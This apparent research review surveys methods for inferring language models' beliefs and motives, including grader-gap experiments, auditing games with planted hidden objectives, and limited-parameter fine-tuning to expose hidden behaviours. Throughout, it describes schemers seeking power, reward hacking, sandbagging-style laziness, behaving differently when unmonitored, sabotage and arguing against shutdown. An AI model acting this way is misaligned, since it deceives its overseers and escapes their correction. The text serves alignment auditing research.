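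The evidence that the model uses this map is weak. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or goal had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they did it at every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. The researchers also gave the model its goal in the prompt, so they studied how it pursues a known goal and didn't show how to discover an unknown one.

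*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that is right, researchers can test whether attributing a goal or belief to a model helps them predict what it will do.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran such a test for beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model answered 16 separate prompts per case. In three, it judged how likely something was, such as that the patient had the disease. In the other 13, it made a decision, such as whether to order a test.

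If one belief lies behind all these answers, a single number z between 0 and 1 should predict them. A flexible enough formula could squeeze almost any behaviour into one number, so Smolin and Wilder used a very restricted one for each yes-or-no decision:

logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z), with b > 0

where logit(x) means ln(x / (1 − x)). As z rises, the model should say yes more often, and b determines how sharply. The chance of a yes is one half when logit(z) = −a / b. For example, if a is 1.4 and b is 2, the model switches from mostly no to mostly yes at z = 0.33.

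The researchers fitted the formulas on some cases. For new cases, they inferred z from some of a model's answers and predicted the rest. In the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers or a more flexible formula did not noticeably improve the predictions.

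Smolin and Wilder also tested prompts unlike those used for fitting. A bet that wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't is worth taking when 2z > 1 − z, or z > 1/3. An instruction to act above a probability of 33% implies the same cut-off, and so does a statement that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. They fitted the formula to two of these framings in two subject areas, then used it to predict answers to the third framing in a third area. For the strongest models, the predictions still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

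The same design would be a good test of any latent explanation, including a trait or a goal. Researchers would limit how the hidden variable can affect behaviour, use it to predict behaviour in new kinds of situation, and check whether a richer explanation does better. Few of the trait studies have passed such a demanding test.

The study still has to deal with the problem of cancelling signs, because replacing z with 1 − z and reversing the sign of b would fit the decisions equally well. Smolin and Wilder rule this out by requiring b to be positive and treating a model's stated probability as a sincere but noisy report of z. Most of the decision prompts also specified the payoffs or the cut-off, so the study infers beliefs when the goal is largely given. Inferring beliefs and goals together would be harder.

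The belief also depends partly on the particular conversation. For two models, the researchers sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning.

### Rival motives behind the same traits

A trait score summarises how a model acts in the situations researchers sampled. Suppose one model is helpful because it prioritises the user's benefit, and another because it complies when it detects signs of monitoring. Both would score high on helpfulness. They would differ only in unusual cases, such as when the second model detects no monitoring, and a catalogue of traits drawn from ordinary prompts would probably not cover those cases.

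Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain why training may not separate such rivals either. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations lead to rewarded behaviour, regardless of their aim. Mallen and Shlegeris consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a model trained to judge its work. Three kinds of motive could earn the maximum reward:

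- *Fitness-seekers* want reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as influence over how the AI behaves after training.
- *Schemers* have a later aim, such as producing paperclips in the long run, and pursue reward so that training leaves them with enough influence to achieve it.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing tests in one context and pleasing the judge in another.

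After training, fitness-seekers would probably keep following local incentives. Schemers would try to gain power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. A kludge might behave much as it did in training, or very differently, depending on its parts. The motive the developers intended may earn less reward than any of these, for instance when a faulty test rewards a wrong answer.

An experiment could sometimes distinguish between rival explanations of a model's behaviour. Developers could credibly offer high reward for harmful behaviour that they would later try to train away. An AI that wants reward should accept, while one that wants lasting influence should refuse so that it stays undetected.

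Mallen and Shlegeris do not settle which motive is most likely. A single general motive may be simpler to represent than many narrow ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are also many more possible long-term goals than kinds of reward-seeking, which favours schemers. But narrow habits are quicker to compute, which favours kludges. These arguments are not based on measurements. By "motivation" the two mean only a description that predicts behaviour, and they do not claim that a matching mechanism exists. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

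In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on many tasks whose scoring it could exploit. The model took harmful actions in simulations where they could satisfy a grader, but appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader or a rewarded way to misbehave. A trait profile based on those evaluations would have accurately described the model's behaviour in them but been badly wrong about its behaviour in the simulations.

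Inverse constitution learning is a proposal for going beyond trait catalogues. A constitution here is a statement of a model's values and their order of precedence, much like a model specification. Researchers would use a model's choices, explanations and activations to try to reconstruct the constitution it follows in practice. Recovering even one layer of this hierarchy could be useful. If avoiding harm outranks helpfulness, for example, the reconstruction should predict how serious a risk must be before the model stops helping.

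The value rankings by Hua and colleagues are a step in this direction, but they give each value one fixed strength. With ten principles in a strict and constant order, 45 pairwise contests would reveal the whole order. If the winner depends on whether the model thinks someone is watching, researchers must run every contest under both conditions, and each further condition of this kind doubles the number. The order may also be hard to describe in English. Several constitutions could still fit the same choices, which is why the proposal calls for internal evidence and for experiments in which rival motives would lead to different behaviour.

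### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues designed such an experiment to find out whether a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write loops in Python), while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The measure is

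grader gap = rate of comprehensions in copy 1 − rate of comprehensions in copy 2

If the first copy uses comprehensions 85% of the time and the second 25%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. The comparison needs two authorities because a model that learned only about the grader might use comprehensions for other reasons. It might infer that users like them too, or the documents might have made it more likely to use comprehensions just by mentioning them.

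The researchers applied the method to successive versions of a model from an OpenAI o3 training run that had no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In one test of honesty, the model had promised not to use a tool it needed for its task. Its beliefs about what the grader rewarded had far more effect on whether it kept the promise in the late version than in the early one.

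To check the measure against known answers, they trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to defer to the user, one to the grader and one to OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it was trained to defer to. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to exploit its reward, had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. These results are strong evidence that the method detects sensitivity to a grader, at least in coding style. But a fitness-seeker, which pursues the grader's approval for its own sake, could have the same gap as a schemer, which uses that approval to protect some other goal.

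### Whether traits are enough

Defenders of trait descriptions can reply that most people don't need to know a model's motives. Someone choosing a writing assistant wants to know whether it is terse or flattering, and a trait profile can show this if the tests resemble ordinary use. The persona selection model, which emphasises the Assistant's traits, somewhat supports this reply. If a model's motives are a kludge, a separate trait profile for each context might even be the best explanation available.

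The reply is much weaker for rare situations. Suppose two motives lead to different behaviour in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 random conversations would miss the difference about 90% of the time, but it would occur about 100 times a day in a service that handles a million conversations daily. More testing of the same kind would help only if the tests included the conditions in which the behaviour differs, such as an absence of oversight.

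Anthropic's *Persona selection model* raises the further possibility that post-training gives models goals beyond producing plausible text, separate from those of any character they play. It also notes that models may become less like personas as post-training grows longer. Traits therefore seem sufficient for routine predictions about familiar uses, but not for trusting a model when its incentives change.

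### Models with planted objectives

To test whether they can identify a model's objective, researchers can plant one and ask others to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting its reward, then gave it to four teams of auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the same game with an AI agent as the auditor. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the model's training data were key to winning. In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by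 questioning the model. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on a new one.

To study more than one example, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. They used two ways to instil each behaviour and two ways to stop the model from disclosing it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

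| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Answers begun for the model, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The honesty vector hurt the investigation partly because steered models often claimed faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

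One model with a planted behaviour gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the investigator had it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions. Tools that read activations did not help here. With a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, features from a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successes in 16 attempts from one to eight, and generated prompts raised it to 15.

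In the original game, the evidence that identified the objective came largely from training data and the model's internals, while in *AuditBench* it came mostly from what models wrote in response to unusual prompts. In the successful cases described in detail, the investigator formed a hypothesis from a clue and confirmed it with targeted questions. Clues alone were often not enough. For a model that wrote code to fit specific test cases, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

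Planted objectives may be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, from which researchers can work out the subject. Many of the *AuditBench* behaviours are habits, such as flattery, which an investigator can identify without learning what they are for. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent caught three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and flagged neither of two harmless models.

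### Fine-tuning a small part of a model

A method published in November 2026 looks for hidden behaviours without searching for the prompts that trigger them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) had shown that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, which suggests that the training draws out abilities the model already has. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied a similar idea to behaviour. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should pick it up more easily. They compare the result with training all the parameters:

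recovered elicitability = score with a fraction of the parameters / score with all of them

If an LLM judge scores the behaviour at 48 after the limited training and 80 after the full training, the value is 0.6.

To run a test in which the hidden behaviours were known, the researchers trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the responses. The behaviours included sycophancy, laziness and arguing against being shut down. Each version had a control that always behaved well. Ten attempts to expose the behaviours, by starting the model's answer or recasting it as another character, did not distinguish the versions from their controls. Limited fine-tuning did, and in most cases it worked best with 3% to 10% of the parameters. When the researchers trained each version on all five behaviours using 5% of the parameters, every version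 except the lazy one readily learned its own hidden behaviour and not the others.

The method also separated seven *AuditBench* models from the unmodified Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviours. The researchers had chosen these models partly because they showed their behaviours clearly. In Qwen3.6-35B, which had no planted behaviour, 5% of the parameters gave a value of 0.64 for pretending to have run code, which a large search had already found in the model. The values for lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs were 0.00. Safety training may make those two behaviours harder to learn, so it would be more informative to compare the values for all three behaviours with those of other models.

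Auditors would have to choose how many parameters to train. Training too many teaches the behaviour to any model, and training too few teaches nothing. The useful range varies. In one comparison, Gemma 3 27B needed 15% to 25% of the parameters to be trained before it showed its full tendency towards emotional distress, but in another it needed only 5%. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. Auditors must also already suspect a behaviour in order to write examples of it.

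Limited fine-tuning also doesn't show what triggers a behaviour. An auditor might find that a model readily learns to argue against its own shutdown, but still not know when it does so, or whether the behaviour comes from a goal of surviving, a goal of finishing its task, or playing a character from science fiction.
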